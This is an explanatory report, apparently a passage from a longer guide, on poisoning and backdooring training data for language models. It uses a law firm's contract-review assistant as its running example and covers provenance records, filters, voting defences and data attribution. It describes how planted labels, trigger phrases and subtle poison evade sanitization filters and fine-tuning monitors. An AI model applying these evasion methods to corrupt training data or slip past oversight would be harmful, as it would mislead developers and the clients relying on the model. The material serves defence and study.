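The G7 fields are voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list nobody has to follow can't serve as a minimum. They also argue that some of its entries are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Companies already sell tools that produce bills of materials, and the two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have space for AI data, but there is no agreement on which fields every bill must contain. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark missing information as a "known unknown". That would help buyers, who can't tell from a blank field whether the vendor doesn't know, won't say or didn't check.

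### Two early designs

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed in 2017 to use provenance for finding poison before training. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls some of the sources but not all of them, so the poisoned examples should share an origin. Their method needs a provenance field to group by, such as the device or account that each example came from, and a set of trusted examples for testing. It works as follows:

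1. Divide the untrusted data D into groups by origin.
2. For each group Dᵢ, train one model on D and another on D without Dᵢ.
3. Test both on the trusted examples. If the model trained without Dᵢ is more accurate, flag the group and remove it from D before testing the next one.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, made this comparison for individual examples. That takes at least one training run per example, and a single example may have too little effect to notice. Grouping examples by source makes the effect larger and requires only one comparison per source.

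When an organisation has no trusted examples, the method randomly splits each group evenly between the training data and the test data. To judge a group, it removes that group from both sets, because any poisoned examples left in the test data would affect the result. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrated the problem with 200 legitimate points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison only from the training data lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the poison looked beneficial. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%.

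The main experiments simulated a network of sensors with ten honest devices and two compromised ones. The compromised devices supplied 200 of the 1,000 training points, which lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence started to help with 120 trusted examples, and with 280 the model performed nearly as well as one trained only on legitimate data. Against a second attack, on images of handwritten digits, 90 trusted examples were enough for a large improvement.

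The defence worked less well in other settings. With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, the model was slightly less accurate with the defence (83.4%) than without it (85.8%), presumably because the method discarded honest data. With 20% compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 62.1% to 72.8%, still far below the 93.0% of a model trained on clean data. Baracaldo and colleagues did not fully test the version that uses no trusted examples, and left that for later work.

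The method assumes an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. The law firm's attacker does not, but the method could still work if the firm chooses its test and its groups well. Suppose labeller 23 supplied all 250 false labels, and other people correctly labelled 50 uncapped indemnities. By the earlier formula, the model gives "standard" a probability of 250/300, or 83%. Without labeller 23's clauses, that probability drops to zero, and the model would do far better on a trusted test with many uncapped indemnities.

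Grouping by batch would fail if the false labels were spread over all 40 batches, because dropping one batch would remove only about six of them and the probability that the model answers "standard" would stay at about 83%. Grouping by labeller also fails if two people each add half of the false labels. Dropping either person's labels leaves 125 false labels against 50 correct ones, or 71%, so the model still answers "standard" and neither person looks responsible. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion between sources for later research. A trigger phrase defeats the method completely, as it does any test on clauses without the phrase.

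*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that lets each person in the chain confirm that nobody has altered what the previous person signed. It does not look for poison. The dataset's creator signs a record containing the dataset's hashes, and the makers of the training software do the same for their software. The developer checks all these records before training, then signs a record for the finished model that points back to the data and software. Users check the model's record before they run the model.

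Large datasets can have a separate hash for each chunk, so the software can keep checking the data during training. VAMP also enters each record in a ledger that preserves the order of publication, so users do not have to rely on the signer's clock.

Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no experiments with poisoned data. They note that statistical detectors raise false alarms and miss attacks, and they conclude that matching hashes assure the system's integrity. But like any hash check, this detects only changes made after signing. C2PA's guidance, which cites their paper and follows a similar design, has the same limit.

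### What a true record does for the law firm

Suppose the vendor's records are complete and honest, and a lawyer notices that the training file labels an uncapped indemnity "standard". The record lists the vendor as the source, and the hash still matches, so nobody at the firm changed the label after delivery and the error came from the vendor. This clears the firm's staff, but it doesn't show whether any other labels are wrong among the 20,000 clauses, out of 24,000, that came from the vendor.

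The labeller field narrows the search much further. If labeller 23 handled 800 clauses and a lawyer needs two minutes for each, checking them takes about 27 hours, compared with 800 hours for the whole file. The firm can set those clauses aside and keep using the rest while the lawyer checks them.

Labeller 23 may still be innocent. Someone else may have used the labeller's stolen password, or the vendor's instructions may have described uncapped indemnities as standard. If the instructions were wrong, other labellers who followed them would have made the same mistake, and the records would help the firm find the clauses they labelled too.

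### False, missing and merged records

A signed provenance record can still be false. If a labeller pasted clauses into a chatbot and submitted its answers, the vendor might sign "generating model: none" in good faith. A dishonest vendor could sign the same entry knowing it was false. In both cases, the signed record gives the firm evidence of what the vendor claimed, which could help in a contract dispute, but the model has already been trained on the labels.

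Provenance records kept in sidecar files are easy to lose. An employee may innocently copy the data file without its record, and the copy then looks just like a dataset that never had one. An attacker can therefore easily get around the system by delivering altered data with no record. Signing protects the firm only if the firm refuses data without a valid record, which in practice would rule out many public datasets.

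The best evidence on how complete dataset records are comes from Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections and compared the licence shown for each dataset on three popular websites with the one they found in the creators' own pages and papers.

| Website | Licence missing | Licence shown as too permissive |
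|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After this search, 31% of the datasets still had no identifiable licence. Mahari and colleagues think the overly permissive entries arose mainly because people took the licence of a project's code to be the licence of its data. The audit shows how badly people maintain a field that has legal consequences and takes one line to fill in. Other fields that nobody enforces may well be worse. However, the audit didn't look for poisoning, and a wrong licence doesn't make a dataset dangerous.

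These figures are from 2023, and practice may have improved. In most years before 2022, between 50% and 80% of new datasets came without a licence, compared with 12% of those released in 2023.

Merging datasets damages provenance more than carelessness over licences does. Developers combine hundreds of datasets into a collection, others repackage that collection, and each new version tends to cite only the previous one. Mahari and colleagues report that the original sources often get lost. To recover them, volunteers read about 500 academic papers. Even then, 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not identified. A vendor who sold clauses from such a collection could truthfully list the collection as the source, and the firm would still not know who wrote the clauses.

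A merged file can still show where each row came from if every row includes the identifier of its provenance record. The law firm could do this by adding one column when it combines the vendor's clauses with its own. The firm can't restore identifiers that somebody dropped before the data reached the vendor.

Model-written examples are also hard to trace fully. In the same audit, 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained model-generated text, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a record can list the prompts and reference files used to generate an item. If the vendor kept such records, the firm could find every clause that a particular chatbot had drafted, which would be useful if someone later found a backdoor in that chatbot. But tracing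 the clauses further back would require the chatbot's training data, which its developer has probably not published.

### What developers disclose about base models

The firm has the same problem with its downloaded base model. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret, so the origin fields are most likely to be empty for the models people use most.

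EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, developers can give less detail about licensed data, and regulators have been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026.

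The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries using a method by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). Its tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but for which the group could find none. These are some of its grades, from A+ down to F:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
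| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Smaller developers received the best grades, and several of them prioritize openness. A firm that cares about provenance could choose one of their models, but would probably have to accept a less capable assistant.

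AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the gaps the group found in August. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl but did not say which dated versions they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template asks for domains. Some described their filters with wording such as "may use", so it is unclear whether they applied them to the model in question.

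Most of the summaries omit the crawl version, so if researchers found planted text in one month's crawl, the law firm couldn't use them to find out whether its base model had trained on that month. Maynard, who compiled a separate dataset of the summaries, adds that there is no official register of them and that no outsider audits the answers. Even a complete and accurate summary would describe sources in bulk, so it wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned pages among billions.

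### Whether a developer can prove what it trained on

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their training data but usually made general claims that nobody could check. Testing a statement by repeating the whole training run and comparing the weights would cost as much as the original run, and small hardware variations mean the weights would never match exactly.

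Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a procedure that requires less computation. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The auditor then looks for signs that this material did not produce the model.

One test relies on a model's short-term memory for what it has just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

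M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

A high M means the model finds d unusually easy to predict. On average, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then slowly declines. If a developer invents a checkpoint or claims the wrong data for it, the peak is missing or appears in the wrong place. The auditor can detect this using 1% of the data.

A second safeguard requires the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the examples from a random seed, which is a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example changes the seed and therefore the entire order. This prevents a dishonest developer from training on one dataset and afterwards constructing an innocent-looking one that would lead to the same weights.

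If a section of the run looks suspicious, the auditor retrains only that section and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting this retraining. They tried the procedure on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It exposed a transcript assembled from two different runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle.

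Undisclosed extra data is harder to catch, because the auditor can't test the model's memory of examples the auditor doesn't have. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% secret data, taken from a code website, to one of the training run's 18 sections. The memory test did not detect it, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount during that section, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

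That 5% was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the number in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The procedure would also pass a model whose declared data contained poisoned web comments, since the model did train on them.

The procedure also requires the developer to reveal its data, weights and code to the auditor, who needs hardware capable of repeating parts of the run. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output, because that output doesn't exist when training starts.

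C2PA's guidance offers a more modest option, in which the model's record includes an attestation about the software and computers that produced the model. This would give the law firm some evidence of how the developer trained it. To learn what data the developer used, the firm would still need a hash of the training data in the same record, and would need the developer to let an auditor open the files.

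## Poison that looks like ordinary data, and how far content checks find it

A person or a program has to read the clauses to find labels that were already false when the vendor hashed and signed the data. Reading them works when poisoned examples look wrong or unusual, but an attacker can choose examples that don't.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest check is for a lawyer to read some of the clauses and see whether the labels are right. If the lawyer picks n of the 24,000 clauses at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 250 bad ones is about:

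1 − (1 − 250/24,000)ⁿ

| Clauses read | Chance of at least one bad clause | Bad clauses expected | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 0.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 1 | 3.3 hours |
| 285 | 95% | 3 | 9.5 hours |
| 436 | 99% | 4.5 | 14.5 hours |

The sample has to come from the whole file. If all 250 false labels are in one batch and the lawyer reads only one batch, the chance of choosing the batch with the false labels is 1 in 40.

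The formula gives the chance that the lawyer reads a bad clause, but the lawyer may not recognise it as bad. Suppose honest labellers get 5% of clauses wrong. A sample of 285 would then contain about 14 honest mistakes and three planted ones, and the lawyer might correct all 17 and attribute them to slight carelessness by the vendor. Some of the planted labels may also look like defensible judgements. If the lawyer recognises only one bad label in five, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 285 falls from 95% to 45%, and restoring it to 95% takes a sample of about 1,400. Even a lawyer who corrects a false label may not notice that the clause also contains a trigger phrase.

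Sorting the clauses by type before sampling helps a great deal. If the file has 300 uncapped indemnities and 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of ten of these would include about eight wrongly marked "standard", which is hard to explain as carelessness. But the firm has to think of checking that group, which is difficult because contracts contain many kinds of clause.

### What automated filters look for

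A word-frequency filter compares the new data with data the firm already trusts. For each word w, it calculates:

ratio(w) = share of w among all words in the new data / share of w among all words in the trusted data

It then removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. If the attacker's trigger phrase includes an invented company name, that name's ratio will be very high. A phrase made of ordinary contract words barely changes the counts, and a false label on an ordinary clause doesn't change them at all.

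Other filters convert each example into a list of numbers, using either a separate encoder or the internal values of a model trained on the data. Activation clustering divides the examples with each label into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. A spectral test finds the direction in which the examples vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. Both may work on a trigger phrase, since a model that marks a clause "standard" because of the phrase may represent it differently from a clause that really is standard. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters depend on poisoned examples lying far from clean ones, and an attacker can create poisoned examples that don't.

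A language model can also review the data and, unlike the other filters, check whether a label makes sense. But it may be no better than a tired human reviewer at telling a planted label from an honest mistake.

In paraphrasing, another model rewrites every example without checking which ones are poisoned. This is meant to destroy the exact wording that carries the attack. For the law firm, it might break up a trigger phrase, but an uncapped indemnity would still be labelled "standard" after rewording.

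### Attacks designed around the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters on simple classifiers. Two removed examples far from the average of their class, each measuring distance differently. A third removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, and a fourth removed those that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. The fifth trained a model on all the data and discarded the examples with the highest loss.

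These filters stopped all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but not the attacks they designed themselves, which added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. Their attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. For example, a group of similar poisoned examples can pass the nearest-neighbour test because each one has close neighbours.

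The contract example shows how the loss filter can fail. Uncapped indemnities have 50 correct labels and the 250 false ones, so the model gives "standard" a probability of 83%. Its loss is then 0.18 on each false label and 1.79 on each correct one. A filter that discards high-loss examples would remove the 50 correct labels and keep the 250 false ones.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. They also studied only automated filters, and noted that a human expert might still find some poisoned examples odd.

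### Overt poison and a subtler kind

A more recent experiment used poison that might not look odd to a human reader. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on short, apparently neutral answers to everyday questions, such as the names of the primary colours. The attacker's goal was to make the model favour a chosen country, religion or political leader, but the data had no visible connection with that goal. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite president", that the model answered with the attacker's choice.

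The researchers first checked whether their filters worked on known attacks. On a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, both the word-frequency filter and a language-model reviewer caught every poisoned example. The word filter flagged no clean examples, and the reviewer flagged 6% of them. When the researchers told the reviewer what to look for, it also caught all the poison in two datasets designed to change a model's behaviour less directly. The word filter caught all the poison in one of those datasets and none in the other.

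The same kinds of filter found almost none of the subtler poison. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter flagged across four targets. In the "fully informed" versions, the word filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the reviewer had a description of the attack and its target.

| Filter | Ordinary version | Fully informed version |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% | 4.3–5.4% |
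| Language-model reviewer | 0.1–1.2% | 1.4–5.8% |

On clean data, the ordinary versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples respectively, so these figures are about what false alarms alone would produce. Many of the examples the word filter removed simply contained computer code.

Draganov and colleagues then trained four models on what was left after each defence. They count 11 defences, but one of them is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. These are the average success rates for the six defences they tried on all four models:

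| Treatment of the poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequencies, ordinary | 52% |
| Word frequencies, fully informed | 53% |
| Reviewer, ordinary | 53% |
| Reviewer, fully informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

Models trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer less than 1% of the time. Random removal should make little difference, so the five-point increase that followed it suggests roughly how much these averages vary by chance. Only paraphrasing had an effect clearly larger than that, and even then the attack was more than two-thirds as successful as before.

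The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the attack succeeded 63% of the time without any defence. Activation clustering reduced this to 50%, a spectral test made no difference, and two related methods left it at 57% to 58%. All four used numbers from a general-purpose encoder, so the results don't show how well they would work on the internal values of the fine-tuned model. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender wouldn't have. It lowered the average success rate to 32% and stopped the attack completely for one of the four targets.

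### How far the result applies to a law firm

In most of these experiments, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The success of ordinary backdoors, by contrast, depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that clean answers weaken the attack, and that the attack is weaker when training updates all of a model's weights than when it updates only a small adapter, a cheaper method that many organisations use.

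An attacker who controls 250 of the firm's 24,000 clauses controls about 1% of the data, far below the shares in these results. But the vendor supplied 83% of the file, so if one compromised chatbot had written all of the vendor's examples, the firm would be much closer to the experiment's conditions.

The attack was also unpredictable. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, the largest model named 11 of them at least 10 percentage points more often after training, while its rates for the others barely changed. All the data were short answers, and Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the method can cause wrong professional judgements. They saw nothing suspicious in the examples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern. A contract assistant that only outputs "standard" or "needs review" may be harder to attack this way, because the attacker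 would need it to output a wrong label, which a lawyer can check. A subtle preference has more room to appear in advice drafted by an assistant.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a more realistic mixture, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. This was a different kind of poison, meant to make the model reveal questions other people had contributed. The best filter scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A filter that caught 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 62 ordinary ones would score about the same. So filters can also miss most of the poison when it makes up only 2% of the data.

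### Judging examples together

A filter that checks one example at a time can't detect a pattern that exists only across many examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, studied how people can misuse a commercial fine-tuning service to get around a model's safeguards. They showed that ordinary variations in harmless answers can carry hidden information, so each example is harmless on its own. Their attacks worked on OpenAI's service and evaded a stronger monitoring system they had built, which had caught other attacks. They recommend research on defences that examine many examples together.

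Encoded poison is much easier to find when the reviewer knows the code. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave a language-model reviewer the codebook. The reviewer removed all 1,035 encoded examples in each and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. The subtler poison has no known codebook, which may be why a description of the attack helped so little.

That poison does leave a trace in the dataset as a whole. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes how simple text embeddings (the lists of numbers that an encoder produces) can reveal the topic of the hidden preference. The method can use a clean dataset for comparison, and the paper also shows how to estimate the signal when the defender doesn't know which model the attacker used. Such a warning might be enough for the law firm to reject a delivery, even if the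 firm couldn't identify the examples responsible.

To look for false labels, the firm can start with a much simpler check, such as a table of how often each type of clause is marked "standard". If 83% of uncapped indemnities have that label, a lawyer should notice, even though no single clause proves poisoning. The check could still miss a trigger phrase if only a small share of the clauses of each type contain it.

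### Training models that vote

Another approach limits how much poison can change an answer, without trying to find it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed splitting the training data into k separate parts and training one model on each. The models then vote on every new case. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so an attacker who adds an example can't move the others. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one model's vote.

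Suppose a models vote for the winning label and b for the runner-up. The worst thing a changed example can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. After r changes, the winner still wins if:

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2

If 80 of 101 models vote "needs review" and 21 vote "standard", the margin is 59, and no 29 changes to the training data can alter the result. The margin can't exceed the number of models, k, so the guarantee can't cover more than about k/2 changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part of the data. If the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores labels, changing a label affects only one part and counts as one change.

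The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

The guarantee cannot cover 250 scattered clauses with any convenient number of models. With 100 models, each trains on 240 clauses, and the guarantee covers fewer than 50 changes. The false labels average 2.5 per part, and about 92% of the parts contain at least one. Tolerating 250 changed labels requires a margin of more than 500, which means at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 48 clauses. If one model in ten disagrees, the firm needs 626 models, each trained on about 38 clauses.

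Models trained on so little data tend to be less accurate. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. "Tolerated" is the number of changes the method could withstand for at least half the test images.

| Models | Accuracy, any change allowed | Changes tolerated | Accuracy, only labels at risk | Label changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
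| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

In the two right-hand columns, the images are trustworthy, so all the models can first learn general visual features from the full set and then need only a few labels each. The law firm is in a similar position, because its base model has already learned a lot about language. With 1,000 models, the firm might keep good average accuracy and tolerate more than 250 false labels on common clauses. But the file may contain only 50 correctly labelled uncapped indemnities, so at least 95% of those models would be trained without one. Their votes on such clauses would depend on what the base model had already learned, and the winning margin could be small on the clauses the attacker is targeting. The firm would also have to run 1,000 models on every clause.

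The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one bad example is enough to control a model's vote. Real attacks are usually weaker. A model trained on two or three clauses with a trigger phrase may not learn the backdoor, since backdoors usually need many more examples. Splitting the file helps less against false labels on all uncapped indemnities. The false labels would still outnumber the correct ones in most of the parts that contain any, so most of the models trained on those parts would learn the same wrong rule.

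*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the voting by adding a second round between the two leading labels, using how strongly each model favours one over the other. Compared with the standard methods, this correctly classified and protected up to 3 to 4 percentage points more of the test images, and the gain was larger when combined with another improvement. Such gains may be limited. If the hypothesis in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn efficiently from small amounts of data.

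### Splitting the data by source

Instead of assigning examples to parts at random, the rule can put all examples from one source in the same part. A bad source can then change only one vote, however many false labels it supplies. Suppose the firm bought its clauses from nine vendors and trained a model on each vendor's data. If seven models vote "needs review" and two vote "standard", the margin is five, so no two dishonest vendors could have changed the result.

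Because the firm in the example has only one vendor, it could split the data by labeller instead, so that labeller 23's 250 false labels count as one vote. Like the provenance-based grouping described earlier, this fails if the false labels are spread over many labellers. It also requires records that the attacker can't forge, because someone who can submit work under ten names gets ten votes.

Splitting by source has a drawback even when the records are accurate. If one labeller handled mostly employment contracts and another mostly leases, each model would be weak on the clauses its labeller rarely saw. Models trained on unpoisoned data would then disagree more often, which reduces the vote's margin and the number of bad sources it can tolerate.

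### From labels to generated text

Levine and Feizi's proof applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. It would cover an assistant that only marks clauses "standard" or "needs review", but not one that writes an explanation or drafts a new clause. Ghitu and Wicker explain why in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). A language model chooses each token partly on the basis of the previous ones, so if poison changes an early token, a guarantee about the later ones no longer holds. There are also vast numbers of possible answers, many with the same meaning. A guarantee that no word will change is therefore hard to achieve and often unnecessary.

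Ghitu and Wicker call that guarantee stability. They distinguish it from validity, which means an attacker can't make the system produce a particular harmful output. In their method, the models vote on one token at a time, and all continue from the winning token. A program then calculates the smallest number of changed training examples that could make the harmful output win.

Their largest experiment divided 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools among 500 small models, with 100 examples each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the data to produce a different valid tool call. The voting system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics chip instead of 0.3 seconds, because the chip had to run the 500 models one after another. Running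 them at once would restore the original speed but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the guaranteed minimum for the median test case fell to 163 changes.

The guarantees for longer text are much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences, and without combining several prompts, the guarantee that an attacker with nine changes could not force the beginning of a chosen unsafe reply covered an average of 8 to 9 tokens. With the basic vote, the guarantee that nothing would change covered less than one token on average.

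Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data and compared a single model with a vote among 20 models. The vote reduced the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons. Where the single model did worst, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. These results apply only to poison in the data that the developer divides among the models. All 20 models started from the same base model, and a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote.

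## How to trace a poisoned model to its data and repair it

Suppose a partner at the law firm notices that the assistant marked an uncapped indemnity "standard" in a contract the client has already signed. Lawyers check 30 similar contracts and find the same mistake in 25 of them. The firm has to find the cause, correct the assistant and work out which other clients received bad advice. How much of this the firm can do depends on what it recorded before anyone noticed the problem.

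### The records an investigation needs

The firm needs a record for every model it has trained, and a log of the work each model did.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Root hash of the training data | Retrieving the exact 24,000 clauses |
| Commit hash of the base model | Starting again from the same weights |
| Versions of the training code and its software libraries | Repeating the same steps |
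| Settings, such as batch size and number of passes | Training in the same way |
| Random seed | Repeating the order of the examples |
| Hash of the finished model | Noticing that someone has replaced it |
| For each answer: date, clause, model and reference documents | Finding the work that a faulty model did |

Some checks take minutes. The firm can compare the hash of the model in use with the hash it recorded when training ended. If they differ, someone may have replaced the weights, and the training data may be fine. The firm can also ask the model about the same clauses with retrieval switched off, because an altered guidance note, once retrieved, could cause the same mistake.

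If neither check explains the fault, the firm retrains the assistant using the recorded data, base model, code and settings. The new weights won't match the old ones exactly, so the firm compares the two models' outputs. If the new model also passes uncapped indemnities, the cause is in one or more of those recorded inputs.

The test should use the exact wording of the clauses that failed, because a lawyer who shortens one might unknowingly remove a trigger phrase.

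### Searching for the first faulty version

The vendor delivered its clauses in 40 batches, so the firm can reconstruct 40 versions of the training data. Version 1 contains the firm's own 4,000 clauses and the first batch, version 2 adds the second batch, and so on. Training a model on every version would take 40 runs, but a binary search for the first poisoned version takes far fewer.

Suppose all 250 false labels are in batch 17. The firm trains on version 20 and finds the fault, so the first faulty version is between 1 and 20. Version 10 is sound, so the first faulty version must be between 11 and 20. The firm then tests version 15, which is sound, versions 18 and 17, which are faulty, and version 16, which is sound. Version 17 is therefore the first faulty one. Each run halves the number of candidates, so 40 versions need at most six runs, because 2⁶ = 64 is more than 40.

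Chance differences between runs can produce a wrong result, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance that six in a row are right is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. Training three times at each step and taking the majority result raises that to about 84%, but requires 18 runs.

The firm should then do one more run on all the data except batch 17. If the fault disappears, the search found the right batch.

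### When the poison is in every batch

The search fails if the attacker has spread the false labels evenly, at about six per batch. Suppose the firm's own clauses include 50 correctly labelled uncapped indemnities and the vendor's include none. By the earlier formula, a model trained on the first n batches gives "standard" a probability of about:

p = 6.25n / (6.25n + 50)

| Training data | False labels | Probability of "standard" |
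|---|---|---|
| Batches 1–4 | 25 | 33% |
| Batches 1–8 | 50 | 50% |
| Batches 1–9 | 56 | 53% |
| All 40 batches | 250 | 83% |
| All except batch 9 | 244 | 83% |

If the firm calls a model faulty when the probability is above 50%, the search ends at batch 9, or at a neighbouring batch if random variation changes a close result. But batch 9 contains no more false labels than the others, and removing it leaves 244 of the 250 false labels in the dataset.

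The extra run without the suspect batch would reveal the error, because the fault would remain. Testing each batch separately wouldn't help, because a model trained on the firm's own clauses and a single batch would give "standard" a probability of only 11%, so every batch would look sound. The firm needs a method that can pick out clauses from different batches.

### Estimating the influence of each example

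Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a particular behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes, as in Reject on Negative Impact. Testing every example this way would take the law firm 24,000 training runs. Removing one of the 250 false labels would lower the probability of "standard" by only about 0.06 percentage points.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. In the notation of Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, slightly simplified, the influence of a training example z on the answer to a question q is:

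influence ≈ −∇B(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

B(q) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "standard" on one of the failed clauses. Its gradient, ∇B(q), shows how that score would respond to a small change in each weight, and ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on the training example would respond. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse accounts for how the other examples limit the weights' movement. A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would raise the score for "standard".

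The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 49 billion billion entries. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out. TracIn, for example, compares the two gradients directly at several checkpoints and adds up the results, so it only works if the firm saved checkpoints during training.

The gradients also take time to compute. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to attribute a finished model's answers takes one or two extra passes through the training data, which often require more computation than the fine-tuning did. *Traceprop* avoids this by saving compressed gradients during training, when the program computes them anyway. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight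 powerful graphics chips. At that rate, the firm's 24,000 clauses would take one such chip about 12 minutes, if the model and the texts were of similar size. *Bergson* (2026), a free software library, includes many of the current methods, so the firm wouldn't have to write its own.

### How well attribution finds poisoned examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested attribution on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 were poisoned. They gave each method a faulty answer and counted how many of the 250 highest-ranked training examples were poisoned. Random guessing would score 5%. These are some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

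| Method | Backdoor examples | Harmful examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.8% | 10.0% | 20.1 hours |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 7.2% | 24.0% | 0.6 hours |
| RepT, the researchers' own method | 99.8% | 98.8% | 0.4 hours |

RepT compares the model's internal activity instead of its weights. For each example, it records the model's state at the end of the prompt and how that state would need to change to make the first word of the answer more likely. It then looks for training examples that resemble the faulty answer in both respects.

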